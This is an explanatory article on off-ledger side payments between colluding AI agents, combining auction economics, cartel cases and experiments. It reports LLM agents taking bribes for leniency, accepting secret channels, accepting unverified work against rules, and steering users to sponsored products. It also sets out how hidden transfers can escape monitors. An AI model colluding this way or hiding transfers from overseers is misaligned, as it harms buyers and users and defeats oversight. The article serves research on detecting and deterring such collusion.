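# Off-ledger side payments between AI agents: transfers through principals, outside markets and shared environments

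## What is an off-ledger side payment between AI agents?

An off-ledger side payment between AI agents is something of value that one agent gives another for its part in a collusive scheme, in a way that doesn't appear in the records a monitor reads. People have long made such payments. Firms that rig bids, for example, often have to compensate the firms that agree to lose, and they have good reason to hide it. AI agents now bid, bargain and pay on behalf of people and companies, so the same problem can arise between them.

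An agent here is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions on someone's behalf. Most agents today combine a large language model with software that lets the model use tools, observe the results and try again. The person or organisation an agent acts for is its principal. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework for the Australian government, adds that others ultimately attribute the agent's actions to the principal.

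Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested the arrangement on a small scale. Anthropic gave each of 69 employees an agent and a budget of $100, and the agents haggled over the employees' belongings without asking them for approval. In the run that counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Afterwards the company paid each employee the $100, plus or minus whatever the agent had earned or spent. The agents had no money of their own. When an agent "gains" something, either its principal is better off or the agent is closer to the goal its principal set, so a side payment can go to the agent or directly to the principal.

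A monitor is a person, firm or program that records and checks transfers between agents. The ledger is the record of transfers that the monitor can read.

Collusion has no universal definition, as Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) note in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. They use the term for any unwanted cooperation between AI systems. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI*, start from the economic definition, a coordinated deviation from the rules that gains an advantage at others' expense. The working definition here is close to both: cooperation between agents that harms a party whose rules or interests they were meant to respect. It does not require intent, which Hammond and colleagues point out can be hard to ascribe to simple trading software.

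### Two bidders and one buyer

Suppose two agents, A and B, bid to supply a service on a platform that records every payment between them. Supplying the service would cost A 60 and B 70. The buyer will pay at most 100.

If they compete, A can win by charging just below B's cost, so the price settles at about 70. A earns 10 and B earns nothing. If B withdraws, A can charge the full 100 and earn 40. The extra 30 is the stake, the total the colluding agents gain. All of it comes from the buyer, who pays 30 more for the same service.

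| | Price | A earns | B earns | Buyer saves, against its limit of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B compete | 70 | 10 | 0 | 30 |
| B withdraws for nothing | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| B withdraws and receives 15 | 100 | 25 | 15 | 0 |

B's withdrawal is the favour, the collusive act that a side payment buys. The OECD (2025) calls this favour bid suppression in its *Guidelines for Fighting Bid Rigging in Public Procurement*. A company doing this agrees not to bid, or withdraws its bid, so that the designated winner gets the contract. B earns nothing whether or not it bids, so it has no reason to withdraw unless A pays it. Any payment above 0 and below 30 leaves both of them better off than competing would, and a payment of 15 splits the stake evenly.

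An antitrust primer from the US Department of Justice describes a close human counterpart, in which a low bidder withdraws in favour of the next lowest and receives a lucrative subcontract that divides the inflated price between them. If A, the cheaper supplier in the example, withdrew and B did the work itself, B would earn 30 where A had earned 10, and the stake would shrink to 20 because the work would cost 10 more. Subcontracting the work back to A would avoid that extra cost.

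Plenty of collusion needs no side payment. When petrol stations in Germany adopted pricing algorithms, margins in markets with two or three sellers rose by roughly 36%, according to a study that Reid and colleagues cite. Each station that charges more keeps its own extra margin, so none has to compensate another. Bidders who meet often can also take turns winning without paying each other. Side payments matter when one party gains from another's sacrifice and the party making the sacrifice cannot count on a turn of its own later.

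The principals may not object. Reid and colleagues observe that algorithmic collusion typically benefits the organisations that deploy the agents and harms consumers and the integrity of the market. They add that it can emerge while the agents are running, without any principal asking for it. In the example, the buyer has a reason to complain but sees only a price of 100 and one bidder.

### Four ways to pay B

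A could send B 15 on the platform. The ledger would then show the winning bidder paying the bidder that had just dropped out, which is about as plain as such evidence gets. The payment stays off the ledger if the value moves through a channel the ledger doesn't record. Four simple cases cover the main kinds of channel.

A's principal might pay B's principal 35 for a batch of data worth 20. A might sell B an asset for 85 on an outside exchange when it would fetch 100 elsewhere. A might pay a third party for something B needs, such as 15 worth of computing time credited to B's account. Or A might do useful work in an environment the two agents share, for example by repairing common software that B would otherwise have spent 15 to repair. In every case B or its principal is 15 better off, and the platform's ledger correctly shows that A paid B nothing.

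The routes differ in how much value they lose. The sale of overpriced data moves the full 15 from one principal to the other, ignoring taxes and fees. The repair might take A effort worth 20 and save B only 15. Transfer efficiency, written *k*, is the share of what the payer gives up that reaches the recipient as value. It runs from 0 to 1, and in this repair example it is 15/20, or 0.75.

### The favour and the payment leave different traces

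A collusive exchange consists of a favour and a payment, and a monitor can easily see one without the other. The platform in the example can see the favour, because its bid log records B's withdrawal. But bidders also withdraw for honest reasons, such as taking on other work or finding that they misjudged their costs. The payment would make the withdrawal suspicious, but it happened outside the platform. A bank that handles the principals' accounts sees one firm pay another for data but knows nothing about the auction.

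Human cases show the same split. In 2023 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that ten firms had rigged bids for 19 demolition and asbestos-removal contracts worth over £150 million in total. The favour there was the cover bid, a bid designed to lose. The CMA's *Lessons learnt after demolition companies fined over £60 million for bid-rigging* (2025) quotes messages between rivals as evidence of the cover bids, including an instruction to a competitor to "go some 8% to 10% above this". Its evidence of the payments includes notebooks, one with a list of projects and the sums owed beside them. Compensation for losing bidders exceeded £500,000 in one instance, but only five of the ten firms took part in such arrangements, so an investigator who looked only for payments would have missed much of the bid-rigging.

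With AI agents, researchers can record both the payment and the favor given in return, and compare them. In *When Transparency Backfires*, Baltaji and Varshney (2026) ran 4,320 games in which five agents received 10 points a round and chose how much to put into a common pool. One agent, the leader, could fine the others for holding back. In some versions, members could also offer the leader points. Baltaji and Varshney built on an earlier bribery game in which a leader who accepted a payment could not punish the payer, so paying guaranteed protection. In their version, the leader could take the points and still fine the member, which let them measure leniency separately from payment.

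Leaders running on GPT-5.6 Luna still gave lighter fines to members who made them an offer. When the leader was told only to maximise its own earnings, members who contributed nothing paid an average fine of 7.7 points if they made no offer and 1.8 if they made one. When the instructions put the group's earnings first, fines were lower overall, but the gap remained, at 2.3 points against 0.7. Agents running on Claude Haiku 5.5 rarely offered the leader anything, and their offers did not bring lighter fines. Because members chose whether to make an offer, the Luna figures show an association but leave some doubt about whether the offers caused the lighter fines. The experimenters had every offer and every fine in one dataset. A monitor would have needed both records to see the connection, since the fines alone would have looked like leniency and the transfers alone like gifts.

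### Missing entries and false ones

People sometimes hide a payment by recording it in the books as something else. Some of the demolition firms covered their compensation payments with false invoices. In an older British case, decided in 2009, the CMA's predecessor, the Office of Fair Trading (OFT), found six payments of between £2,500 and £60,000 to losing bidders. The OFT's *Construction industry in England* says that false invoices facilitated all six. The OECD lists false invoices, which bill for goods, works or services that nobody provided, among the standard methods, alongside subcontracts and cash.

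A payment recorded under a false reason still appears on the ledger with the correct amount and recipient, so an auditor can ask for proof that the claimed work was done. An off-ledger payment has no entry to check, so a monitor must either obtain other records or infer the payment from its effects, such as an unexplained gain by the recipient.

The problem a payment poses depends on which ledger is meant. If B's principal sends A's principal a false invoice for 15, the payment appears in both firms' accounts under a false description, and finding it calls for an audit. The bidding platform records only what passes between A and B, so the payment is missing there, and capturing it calls for a wider record.

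A tamper-proof ledger can still be incomplete. *Breaking the Secret* (2026) proposes a scheme that rewards agents for reporting collusion before it happens, and keeps the deposits and rewards on a blockchain, a shared record designed so that no single participant can rewrite it. The blockchain protects transfers made through the scheme, but it does nothing about payments that two colluding agents make elsewhere.

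### Value and information

Research on collusion between AI systems has often focused on secret messages. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4, now an old model, slipped hidden messages past an equally capable overseer 26% of the time. Reid and colleagues note that agents could also signal through the size of their bids or the timing of their actions. These methods transfer information, which can help A and B agree that B will withdraw, but they do not pay B for withdrawing.

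Baltaji and Varshney's game separates payments from messages. A completed payment takes points from the sender and gives the same number to the recipient, so it doesn't change the group's total earnings. The note that an agent can attach to an offer transfers no points and can only influence what the recipient does next.

Outside a game, the line between messages and payments is less clear, because some information is worth money. If A tells B "withdraw and you will not regret it", B has learned of a plan but is no richer. If A gives B a list of customers that B's principal would have paid 15 for, that is a payment, even though it is text. The sensible test is whether the recipient would be better off with the information even if the collusive plan failed. Unlike money, information can be given away and kept, so handing over the list may cost A far less than 15, or nothing if the two principals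 do not compete for those customers. A monitor that looks only for losses on the payer's side could therefore miss such a payment even if it had A's full accounts.

### Why not forbid agents to exchange anything?

Banning every transfer between agents would stop side payments, but it would also remove most of the reason for having agents trade. In Anthropic's experiment, 46% of the employees asked said they would pay for a service in which agents trade for them. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), an open-source simulated market, was built partly to measure the welfare gains when agents represent both buyers and sellers. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Enables AI Agents to Pay Each Other* (2026) reports that Mastercard has launched a service for very frequent, very small payments between agents. It gives the example of a merchant's agent that sets up an online shop by buying a domain name, hosting, images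 and checkout pages.

Idowu and colleagues warn that penalizing all coordination too heavily can make agents so cautious that they stop cooperating even when cooperation is legitimate and efficient. They also think current detection methods struggle to tell legitimate coordination from harmful coordination.

Suppose that one part of the job would cost A 20, and that B could do it for 10. An honest subcontract at 15 leaves each of them 5 better off and saves 10 in real resources. A ban on dealings between bidders would prevent this saving. Now suppose that B has withdrawn its bid as a favour to A, and that A pays 30 for the same subcontract. B does the same work as before, and the extra 15 is its reward for withdrawing.

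## Why does a payment that the monitor cannot see matter?

When A overpays B by 15 for a subcontract, the extra 15 makes the collusion work by giving B a reason to withdraw from the bidding. If the monitor can find the payment, it can take the 15 back, and B no longer has that reason. Otherwise, the monitor has to give B a reason to keep bidding, which costs money.

Economists have worked on this problem since Jean Tirole's 1986 study of collusion in organisations, which Baliga and Sjöström call seminal in *Contracting with Third Parties* (2009). In a typical model, an owner hires a supervisor to report on a worker. The worker knows what the job costs, and the supervisor sometimes finds out. A report that the job is cheap would cut the worker's pay, so the worker offers the supervisor a share of the money to stay silent. Economists call this secret agreement a side contract.

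Mookherjee, Motta and Tsumagari (2014), in *Weak Ex Ante Collusion and Design of Supervisory Institutions*, list real cases with the same structure, such as an investor who relies on a rating agency or a government that relies on a tax assessor. They note that early models let the supervisor hide evidence but not invent it, and took the cost of passing a bribe as given. Laffont and Martimort (1997) instead analysed agents who collude while each keeps some information from the other, and this private information makes a side contract harder to arrange.

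The auction has no supervisor, but B's bid serves a similar purpose because it is the buyer's only evidence that 100 is too much to pay. A pays B to withhold that bid.

### Visible payments and hidden ones

Baliga and Sjöström distinguish side payments that the enforcer of the official contract can verify from those that it cannot. They call the verifiable case trivial, because the enforcer can punish the collusion it sees. The platform in the example could announce that any bidder who takes money from the winner for withdrawing must hand over twice the sum. A payment of 15 would leave B 15 worse off, and a larger payment would leave it even worse off. Since nobody would pay, the platform would rarely have to collect the penalty, and enforcing the rule would take little work beyond telling bribes from honest subcontracts.

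When the payment is hidden, the platform sees only the withdrawal. It could fine every bidder that withdraws, but that would also punish honest withdrawals and discourage some firms from bidding. The alternative is to make competing more valuable to B than anything A can offer.

### How much must B stand to lose?

B's withdrawal raises A's earnings by the stake, *S*, which is 30 here. A will not give up more than that, and only the share *k* of what A gives up reaches B. The best offer B can receive is therefore worth *kS*. B stays honest if colluding would cost it at least as much:

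*L* ≥ *kS*

Here *L* is what B expects to lose by colluding, such as a reward for a genuine bid. A might offer less and keep part of the stake, but the monitor does not know how A and B will divide it, so it has to allow for the largest offer.

Suppose the buyer pays the reward out of the 30 that it saves when A and B compete.

| Transfer efficiency, *k* | Reward that keeps B honest | What remains of the buyer's saving |
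|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 30 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 27 | 3 |
| 0.6 | 18 | 12 |
| 0.3 | 9 | 21 |

If A can pay B without any loss, the reward needed to keep B honest costs the buyer everything it gains from competition. Cutting *k*, the share of A's payment that reaches B, from 0.9 to 0.3 lowers that reward from 27 to 9, even if the monitor never stops or sees a payment. Making hidden transfers wasteful therefore helps the monitor. The buyer must pay the reward only when B bids low enough to hold down A's price, since otherwise B could collect it for a bid designed to lose.

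A fine works the same way once the monitor adjusts it for the chance of catching B. If the monitor catches one case in ten, the fine has to be 270 when *k* is 0.9 and 90 when *k* is 0.3. A fine larger than B or its principal can pay deters no more than a fine equal to what they have.

Colluders will use the available channel with the highest *k*, so making data sales wasteful achieves nothing if an outside exchange still passes on 90% of the value. Limiting how much they can send through the efficient channel does help. If A can send at most 10 through a channel with a *k* of 0.9 and must send the other 20 through one with a *k* of 0.3, B receives at most 9 + 6, or 15.

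The condition is also cautious, because it ignores what the favour costs the agent that does it. Suppose that A, the cheaper supplier, withdraws and gives up the 10 it would have earned. B gains 30 and can pay up to that amount. If *k* is 0.9, A receives at most 27, a net gain of 17, so a reward of 17 is enough. If *k* is 0.3, A receives at most 9, which is less than the 10 it gave up, so the monitor does not need to offer a reward.

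This effect is strong in some markets. *Data-Driven Contract Design for Multi-Agent Systems with Collusion Detection* (Aguiar, Venkitasubramaniam and Gupta, 2021) models an operator that pays two agents for output such as sensor readings. The operator pays agent *i* the amount *X<sub>i</sub>*(*λ* − *X*<sub>1</sub> − *X*<sub>2</sub>), where *X<sub>i</sub>* is that agent's output and *λ* sets the general level of pay, so each agent's work lowers the rate the other receives. In one collusive plan, the more productive agent does all the work and pays the other to produce nothing.

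With productivity values of 4 and 3 in the paper's equations, a *λ* of 10 and no random noise, the agents earn about 11.1 and 10.1 if they compete. If the weaker agent stands aside, the stronger earns 22.2. The weaker agent needs at least 10.1 to agree, and the stronger can pay up to about 11.1 without ending up worse off. If the payment channel lost much more than a tenth of the payment, the deal would be unprofitable even without any reward or fine.

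Losses on transfers do harm when they also fall on honest trade. In the honest subcontract, a piece of work would cost A 20 but costs B only 10. A will pay at most 20 and B must receive at least 10, so the trade can happen only if at least half of the payment reaches B (*k* ≥ 0.5). A general tax on transfers that lowered *k* to 0.3 would make bribery harder, but it would also prevent this subcontract. Monitoring therefore works best when hidden transfers lose much of their value and recorded ones lose little.

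Making transfers wasteful also doesn't help much if B cares how well A does. Mookherjee and colleagues find that the owner does worse when the supervisor cares somewhat about the worker's welfare, and worse still as that concern grows. In the auction, suppose B values each unit that A gains as much as *w* units of its own. Withdrawing without payment is then worth 30*w* to B, so the reward has to cover 30*k* or 30*w*, whichever is larger. If *w* is 0.5, the reward cannot fall below 15, however wasteful the monitor makes transfers. An agent instructed to help other agents might value their gains in this way.

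The owner benefits when colluders don't know everything about each other. A may not know how much B expects to lose and may offer too little for B to accept. Partly for this reason, Mookherjee and colleagues conclude that the owner still gains from hiring a supervisor who might collude.

### What makes a hidden promise hold?

A and B cannot go to court over a secret bribe, so A can refuse to pay after B withdraws, or B can take the money and bid anyway.

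Repetition can solve this. Suppose that after each auction there is a probability *δ* that the two meet in another like it, and that a cheated partner never colludes again. A owes B a payment *P* after B has withdrawn. By refusing to pay, A keeps *P* now but loses *S* − *P* in every later auction, and it can expect *δ*/(1 − *δ*) of those. A therefore pays if

*P* ≤ *δ*/(1 − *δ*) × (*S* − *P*), which simplifies to *P* ≤ *δS*.

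B receives *kP*, which must at least match the reward it gives up. Both conditions can hold only if the reward is no more than *δkS*. With a *k* of 0.9 and an even chance of meeting again, any reward above 13.5 prevents the deal. If the pair had an enforceable contract, the reward would have to exceed 27. The result is the same if A pays first, because then B is the one tempted to cheat.

Reputation works through the same calculation, which here depends on how likely A's next partner is to know what A did to B. Two agents that meet only once can still trust each other if future partners will hear how they behaved. An agent that can discard its identity has little reputation to lose, unless others hold its principal responsible. Reputation and repetition both require somebody to keep track of who owes what. In the British demolition case, the record was a notebook of projects and sums owed.

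Colluders who exchange the favour and the payment at the same time do not need to trust each other. An intermediary can hold the payment and release it when B withdraws. In Baliga and Sjöström's theory, the enforcer of a contract, official or secret, may be "a computer program that collects inputs and selects an output". They assume the enforcer can use any public action as evidence but cannot look into another enforcer's private proceedings. If the platform publishes its bid log, outsiders can look for suspicious withdrawals, but colluders can also use it to prove that a partner kept its word.

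Secrecy can also work against the colluders. Baliga and Sjöström describe a builder and an outsider who plan to make an architect pay the outsider a fine, which the outsider has promised to share with the builder. If the official proceedings are private, the outsider can claim that no fine was paid, and the builder cannot prove otherwise to whoever enforces their side contract.

Baliga and Sjöström (1998), in *Decentralization and Collusion*, apply the same idea to wages. An employer keeps wages secret and randomly sets some to zero, so a worker who promised a bribe can always claim to have received nothing. They add that a court might find random wages difficult to enforce. The scheme also requires that workers have no other money. AI agents often have no money of their own, but their principals usually do.

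Repeated dealings also help the monitor. Aguiar and colleagues show that their two agents can profit from colluding over a finite number of rounds, even if the operator knows how productive each one is. If the rounds continue indefinitely, however, the operator can compare each agent's average output with what it would produce if the two competed. In the example with productivity values of 4 and 3, the competitive outputs are about 3.1 and 2.9, while the colluding agents produce 4.4 and 0. If both averages are too far off, the operator cuts both agents' pay. The operator doesn't need to see the side payment to run this test, but does need to know the competitive outputs.

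### Favours in place of money

B may accept a favour later instead of a payment now. Suppose A has the lower cost in one auction and B in the next, always 60 against 70, and the higher-cost bidder withdraws each time. Each agent then earns 40 in every second auction instead of 10, and no money passes between them.

Athey and Bagwell showed in 2001 that such exchanges can work even when firms cannot see each other's costs. In their model, firms set prices repeatedly, and each privately learns its own cost every period. A firm with a high cost gives up sales to a lower-cost rival and can expect a larger market share later. When costs take discrete values and the firms are patient enough, they can earn as much as a perfectly coordinated cartel. In a related model by Athey, Bagwell and Sanchirico, firms that are too impatient cannot sustain a rigid collusive price.

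Making transfers wasteful by cutting *k* does little against agents that regularly need favours from each other. A bidder that withdraws today gives up the monitor's reward and expects a gain of 30 in the next auction, if there is one, so the monitor has to offer at least 30*δ*, or 27 when *δ* is 0.9. If the same pair paid each other through a channel with a *k* of 0.3, a reward of 8.1 would be enough. However, a returned favour appears in the platform's own bid log as a pattern of alternating withdrawals, unlike a payment through an outside account.

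### Do AI agents respond to payments?

All of this assumes that an agent weighs a payment against what it stands to lose. Baltaji and Varshney's bribery game, published in November 2026, offers some evidence on whether language models do.

Each game lasted 15 rounds, with the same leader throughout. The points that players put into the common pool were multiplied by 1.5, 2.5 or 3.5 and divided equally among all five players. A player therefore got back 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 of each point they contributed, so withholding all 10 points gained them 7, 5 or 3 points and left the others with less. The leader's fines were supposed to remove that advantage.

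Baltaji and Varshney compared games with fines only, games that also allowed payments, and games with a scripted member that never contributed and offered the leader one point every round. They ran each kind with and without disclosure of past behaviour, and varied the model (two), the leader's instructions (three sets), the pool return (three values) and the limit on fines (two values). They ran 20 games for each combination, 4,320 in total.

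They told every leader to maximise its own earnings. Some leaders also had a duty to maximise the group's earnings, and some of these had instructions to put the group first in a conflict. When the leader ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, members who contributed nothing paid these average fines in the games without disclosure:

| Leader's instructions | No offer to the leader | Offer to the leader |
|---|---|---|
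| Own earnings only | 7.7 | 1.8 |
| Own and group earnings | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| Group earnings first | 2.3 | 0.7 |

At every pool return, a member could gain less by withholding its points than it would lose to a fine of 7.7, but more than it would lose to a fine of 1.8. The comparison is rough because these fines are averages across all the settings, but it suggests that an offer could make free riding profitable when it otherwise wouldn't be. Leaders with a duty to the group imposed fines so low that free riding could be profitable even without an offer.

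The leader also had little to lose by being lenient. Fined points left the game, so a leader that let a member off lost nothing immediately, though it could lose later if contributions fell. *L* in the deterrence condition was therefore small, and a small payment could be enough to secure leniency.

The members' later choices fit this reading. In Luna games without disclosure, members who had avoided a fine after making an offer free rode and made another offer in 75% to 83% of cases. When the leader turned an offer down, members raised their next contribution by 1.2 to 2.9 points on average.

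These figures show only an association, but the researchers did control whether payments were possible. Allowing payments lowered Luna groups' earnings by 8.4% under self-interested leaders, 5.9% under leaders with both goals and 5.5% under leaders who put the group first.

Claude Haiku 5.5 members hardly ever made offers, yet allowing payments still cut earnings by 11.5% under self-interested Haiku leaders. Earnings fell because members contributed less and leaders fined them more, so a fall in group earnings does not by itself show that bribery took place.

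Disclosure did not solve the problem. When players could see past contributions, offers to the leader, the leader's replies and fines, allowing payments reduced Luna groups' earnings by 20.2%, 11.4% and 8.4% under the three sets of instructions. Each loss was larger than in the games without disclosure, but disclosure itself did less harm than the increases suggest. Under self-interested leaders, about half of the increase arose because disclosure raised earnings in the games without payments from 92.5 to 98.4 points a round.

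The results are more mixed when games that allowed payments are compared with and without disclosure. Disclosure lowered earnings significantly in only one of six combinations of model and instructions, by 7.3% under self-interested Luna leaders. Earnings rose by 9.1% in Haiku groups whose leaders put the group first. When the scripted free rider was present, disclosure lowered earnings significantly in five of the six combinations, by 4.5% to 15.2%. Luna members who could see the free rider pay also offered the leader 9 to 16 times as much as those who could not, though the latter offered an average of only 0.05 points a round or less.

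Only the other players received the information, and they could not fine or replace the leader or cancel a payment. They could change only their own contributions and offers. They saw the free riding and the payments together, so we cannot tell from the experiment which discouraged them. It gives good reason to doubt that disclosure to participants is enough, but it did not test disclosure to an outside body that can punish.

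Agents may also collude without anyone paying them. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered agents in two games a private channel or secret hints to share with one partner, and told them this was unfair to the other players. Ten of twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused, but when neutral wording replaced the warning, Qwen accepted the channel 58% of the time and Claude accepted it every time. Many of the twelve models are now old, but newer models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 also accepted the neutral offer.

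Both partners stood to gain directly in these games, so neither had to compensate the other. The instructions also mattered. When Zeng and Rudzicz removed the instruction to maximise survival and points, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hints fell from 100% to 14%. A monitor that calculates *kS* in money alone could therefore misjudge what an agent will do.

### Collusion that continues after the reward stops

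Blocking payments will not end collusion if the agents keep colluding without them. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested a related question. Two agents each checked a piece of code and then decided whether to accept the other's work. The rules let an agent accept only if its partner had sent the complete log of its work. The logs ran from 2,000 to 24,000 characters, but each agent could send only two 200-character messages, so an agent that followed the rules had to reject every time. However, each agent earned 10 points for judging its partner's work correctly and 10 more if its partner also judged correctly, which usually made accepting more profitable.

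Cahyono counted an episode as collusive when both agents accepted. After a pair had colluded twice, Cahyono saved its history and resumed it under different conditions to compare the same pair's behavior across them. The experiment used 15 saved pairs for each of three models. The table gives the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted.

| Condition | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
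|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops and agents are told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Reward continues, with a 10-point penalty for breaking the rule | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Same penalty, with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops and both memories are wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Separate pairs that received no reward never colluded in ten episodes. The reward was necessary to start the collusion, but not to keep it going.

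The scoring may explain what looks like a failure of deterrence in the penalty results. The penalty removed what an agent gained from its own verdict but not what it gained from its partner's. Two agents that accepted each other's correct work still earned 10 points each, while two that rejected it earned nothing, so a pair could have good reason to continue.

The comparison with side payments is also only an analogy. The reward came from the game, and neither agent paid the other. After the reward stopped, the agents lost nothing by accepting, so they could simply continue the habit. B, by contrast, would give up its reward every time it withdrew from an auction. The experiment does not show whether agents would keep colluding after the payments ended if they lost reward by doing so.

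A smaller test suggests that remembering the rewarded episodes helped keep the collusion going. Cahyono limited what five GPT-6-Luna pairs could remember after the reward stopped. Pairs that remembered only their last two episodes stopped colluding at once. Pairs that remembered five stopped gradually, as the rewarded episodes dropped out of memory. In another small test, on database searches instead of code, telling GPT-6-Luna agents that the reward had ended was nearly enough by itself to stop the collusion, which occurred in only 1 of 25 later episodes.

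Cahyono also tested whether GPT-6-Luna agents would return a favour. One agent admitted that its answer might be wrong, reminded its partner that it had accepted the partner's last piece of work, and asked the partner to accept this answer in return. Colluding partners accepted wrong work in 2 of 27 cases, and agents with no shared history accepted it in none of 27. This shows little sign of the reciprocity that an exchange of favours needs, although the partner would also have lost points by accepting work that was probably wrong.

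Replacing one member of a colluding pair did not reliably stop the collusion. With the reward switched off, the remaining colluder still accepted unverified work in 56% to 99% of its verdicts, depending on the model, while the newcomer always refused. Newcomers learned to accept unverified work too when the reward stayed on, and collusion returned within five episodes in half of the GPT-6-Luna runs, 13 of 15 Gemini runs and all 15 DeepSeek runs.

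These results suggest that blocking payments is most useful before agents have begun to collude. Letting complete logs through was the only change that ended established collusion in all three models without wiping memories. Cahyono then planted faulty work, and the colluding agents accepted it in only 2 of 135 cases. In that game, the agents had started to break the rule because they could not do their job while following it. A and B could do their jobs without colluding, but they collude because competition lowers A's price. A monitor that cuts off their payments late may also have to clear their memories.

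## How can value reach an agent through its principal?

A side payment can influence an agent without reaching it. Suppose A's principal pays B's principal 35 for data worth 20. If B works to make its principal better off, its principal's gain of 15 gives B a reason to withdraw from the auction.

The payment influences B only if the gain counts towards B's goal and B can tell that the gain depends on B withdrawing. A data sale in another department doesn't affect B's decision if B is instructed to earn as much as possible from bidding, but it does if B runs the whole business for profit. An agent that manages more of its principal's affairs can therefore be paid in more ways.

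Principals who know about the deal don't have to persuade their agents. B's principal can take the 15 and tell B not to bid. A penalty that lowers B's score or suspends its account then deters collusion only if it harms the principal. Reid and colleagues' framework does not examine failures in which a human principal breaks the agreed rules. The best evidence on such cases comes from human cartels.

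### Payments that the principals arrange

In the early 1990s the five major producers of lysine, an additive for animal feed, formed a worldwide cartel. Each producer had a sales quota, which for 1992 ranged from 6,000 tons for Cheil to 73,500 for Ajinomoto. A company that sold more than its quota had to buy lysine from those that had sold less (Harrington and Skrzypacz, 2011, *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels*).

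Such a purchase can transfer a large sum at an ordinary price. Suppose lysine costs every producer 60 a ton to make and the cartel sells it at 100. A producer that has oversold by 10 tons buys 10 tons from one that fell short. The seller makes a profit of 400. The buyer pays 1,000 but saves 600 by making 10 fewer tons itself, so it gives up 400, all of which reaches the seller (a *k* of 1). Because the buyer paid the same price as any other customer, a monitor looking for overpriced sales would find nothing wrong. In a competitive market, with the price close to 60, the same purchase would transfer almost nothing.

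The purchases also discouraged cheating. In the example, each extra ton earns the overseller at most 40, and the purchase later costs it 40.

The producers of citric acid, used in food and drinks, had a similar scheme based on market shares. A company that exceeded its share one year had to buy from the others the next. At a meeting in November 1991 the members decided that Haarmann and Reimer should buy 7,000 tons from Archer Daniels Midland (ADM), an American company that belonged to both cartels, and Haarmann and Reimer seems to have done so. An older cartel, the International Steel Agreement of 1926, used money instead of purchases. A country that overproduced paid $4 a ton into a common fund, and one that fell short received $2 a ton from it.

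Because each firm's sales were private, the cartels had to keep their own records. An Ajinomoto manager collected the lysine producers' monthly sales figures and drew up scorecards. The producers did not always report honestly, and Ajinomoto itself hid 3,500 tons from the cartel's auditors. Harrington and Skrzypacz show that firms can still have good reason to report truthfully, even when reporting high sales means paying the others, as long as total demand does not vary too much. A tally like this would be better evidence for an investigator than the purchases themselves.

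An ADM executive exposed the lysine cartel and helped the FBI record its members' meetings, according to *Caught In The Act* (Hammond, 2005), a speech by a US Justice Department official. At a meeting in Hawaii in March 1994, a participant from ADM explained how the year-end purchases removed the incentive to cheat. The inquiry then led investigators to the citric acid cartel and three others. ADM agreed to pay a $100 million fine for its part in the lysine and citric acid cartels. *Archer Daniels Midland Co. to Plead Guilty and Pay $100 Million* (U.S. Department of Justice, 1996) called it the largest criminal antitrust fine ever.

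### Payments that the principal does not know about

An agent that controls its principal's spending can make the payment without telling anyone. Suppose A also buys packaging for its principal, and pays B's principal 115 for packaging that costs 100 elsewhere. A's principal loses 15 on the packaging but earns 30 more from the auction, for a net gain of 15. Its accounts show a profitable contract and a slightly expensive supplier. A manager reviewing only the purchasing might object, but one looking at total profit would have no reason to.

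Human intermediaries have steered their clients' spending for their own benefit. Businesses hired Marsh & McLennan, then the world's largest insurance broker, to find them good cover at a low price. Insurers typically paid a broker a 10% commission, which the client knew about. But many also paid "contingent commissions" that depended on how much business the broker sent them or how profitable it was. In *Testimony of New York State Attorney General Eliot Spitzer*, Spitzer (2004) put Marsh's 2003 income from contingent commissions at $845 million. Insurance Journal (2004) reported that his complaint a month earlier had put the figure at about $800 million and quoted a Marsh executive who allegedly told colleagues to place business with insurers that, among other things, "pay us the most".

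According to Spitzer, Marsh also rigged bids to deliver the business, arranging for some insurers to submit inflated quotes and for others not to bid, so that a favoured insurer would win.

Insurers could also pay brokers by becoming their customers. Insurers buy insurance of their own, called reinsurance, and some brokers sent clients to an insurer on condition that it bought reinsurance through them. The broker earned an ordinary, disclosed commission on the reinsurance, and only the condition was secret. As with the lysine purchases, each transaction could look normal on its own.

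An anonymous letter that reached Spitzer's office in March 2004 exposed the arrangement. It said that Marsh was taking money from both its clients and the insurers, according to EBSCO's *Insurance Brokerage Marsh & McLennan Is Charged with Fraud*. Investigators subpoenaed e-mails, and that September a law student reading them found one that described a faked bid for a school district in South Carolina. Marsh settled in January 2005 without admitting the allegations and agreed to pay its clients $850 million.

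Marsh kept the commissions for itself, but when an AI agent steers a purchase, the commission goes to whoever runs the agent, who may not be the person it is advising.

### Do AI agents steer purchases?

Companies that run chatbots have begun to sell advertising in them. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) recounts that Google brought adverts to its AI search summaries on desktop in May 2025 and that OpenAI began testing them in ChatGPT in January 2026. A chatbot may therefore have to choose between what suits the user and what earns its operator money.

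Many models favour the operator over the user when the operator's instructions encourage it. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested 23 models and found that most put the company's incentives ahead of the user's welfare in a range of situations. For example, Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored product 83% of the time when it was almost twice as expensive as the alternative. Users can counter this quite easily with a short prompt. In *Just Ask for a Table*, the most effective one cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open-source models, and to zero in two OpenAI models.

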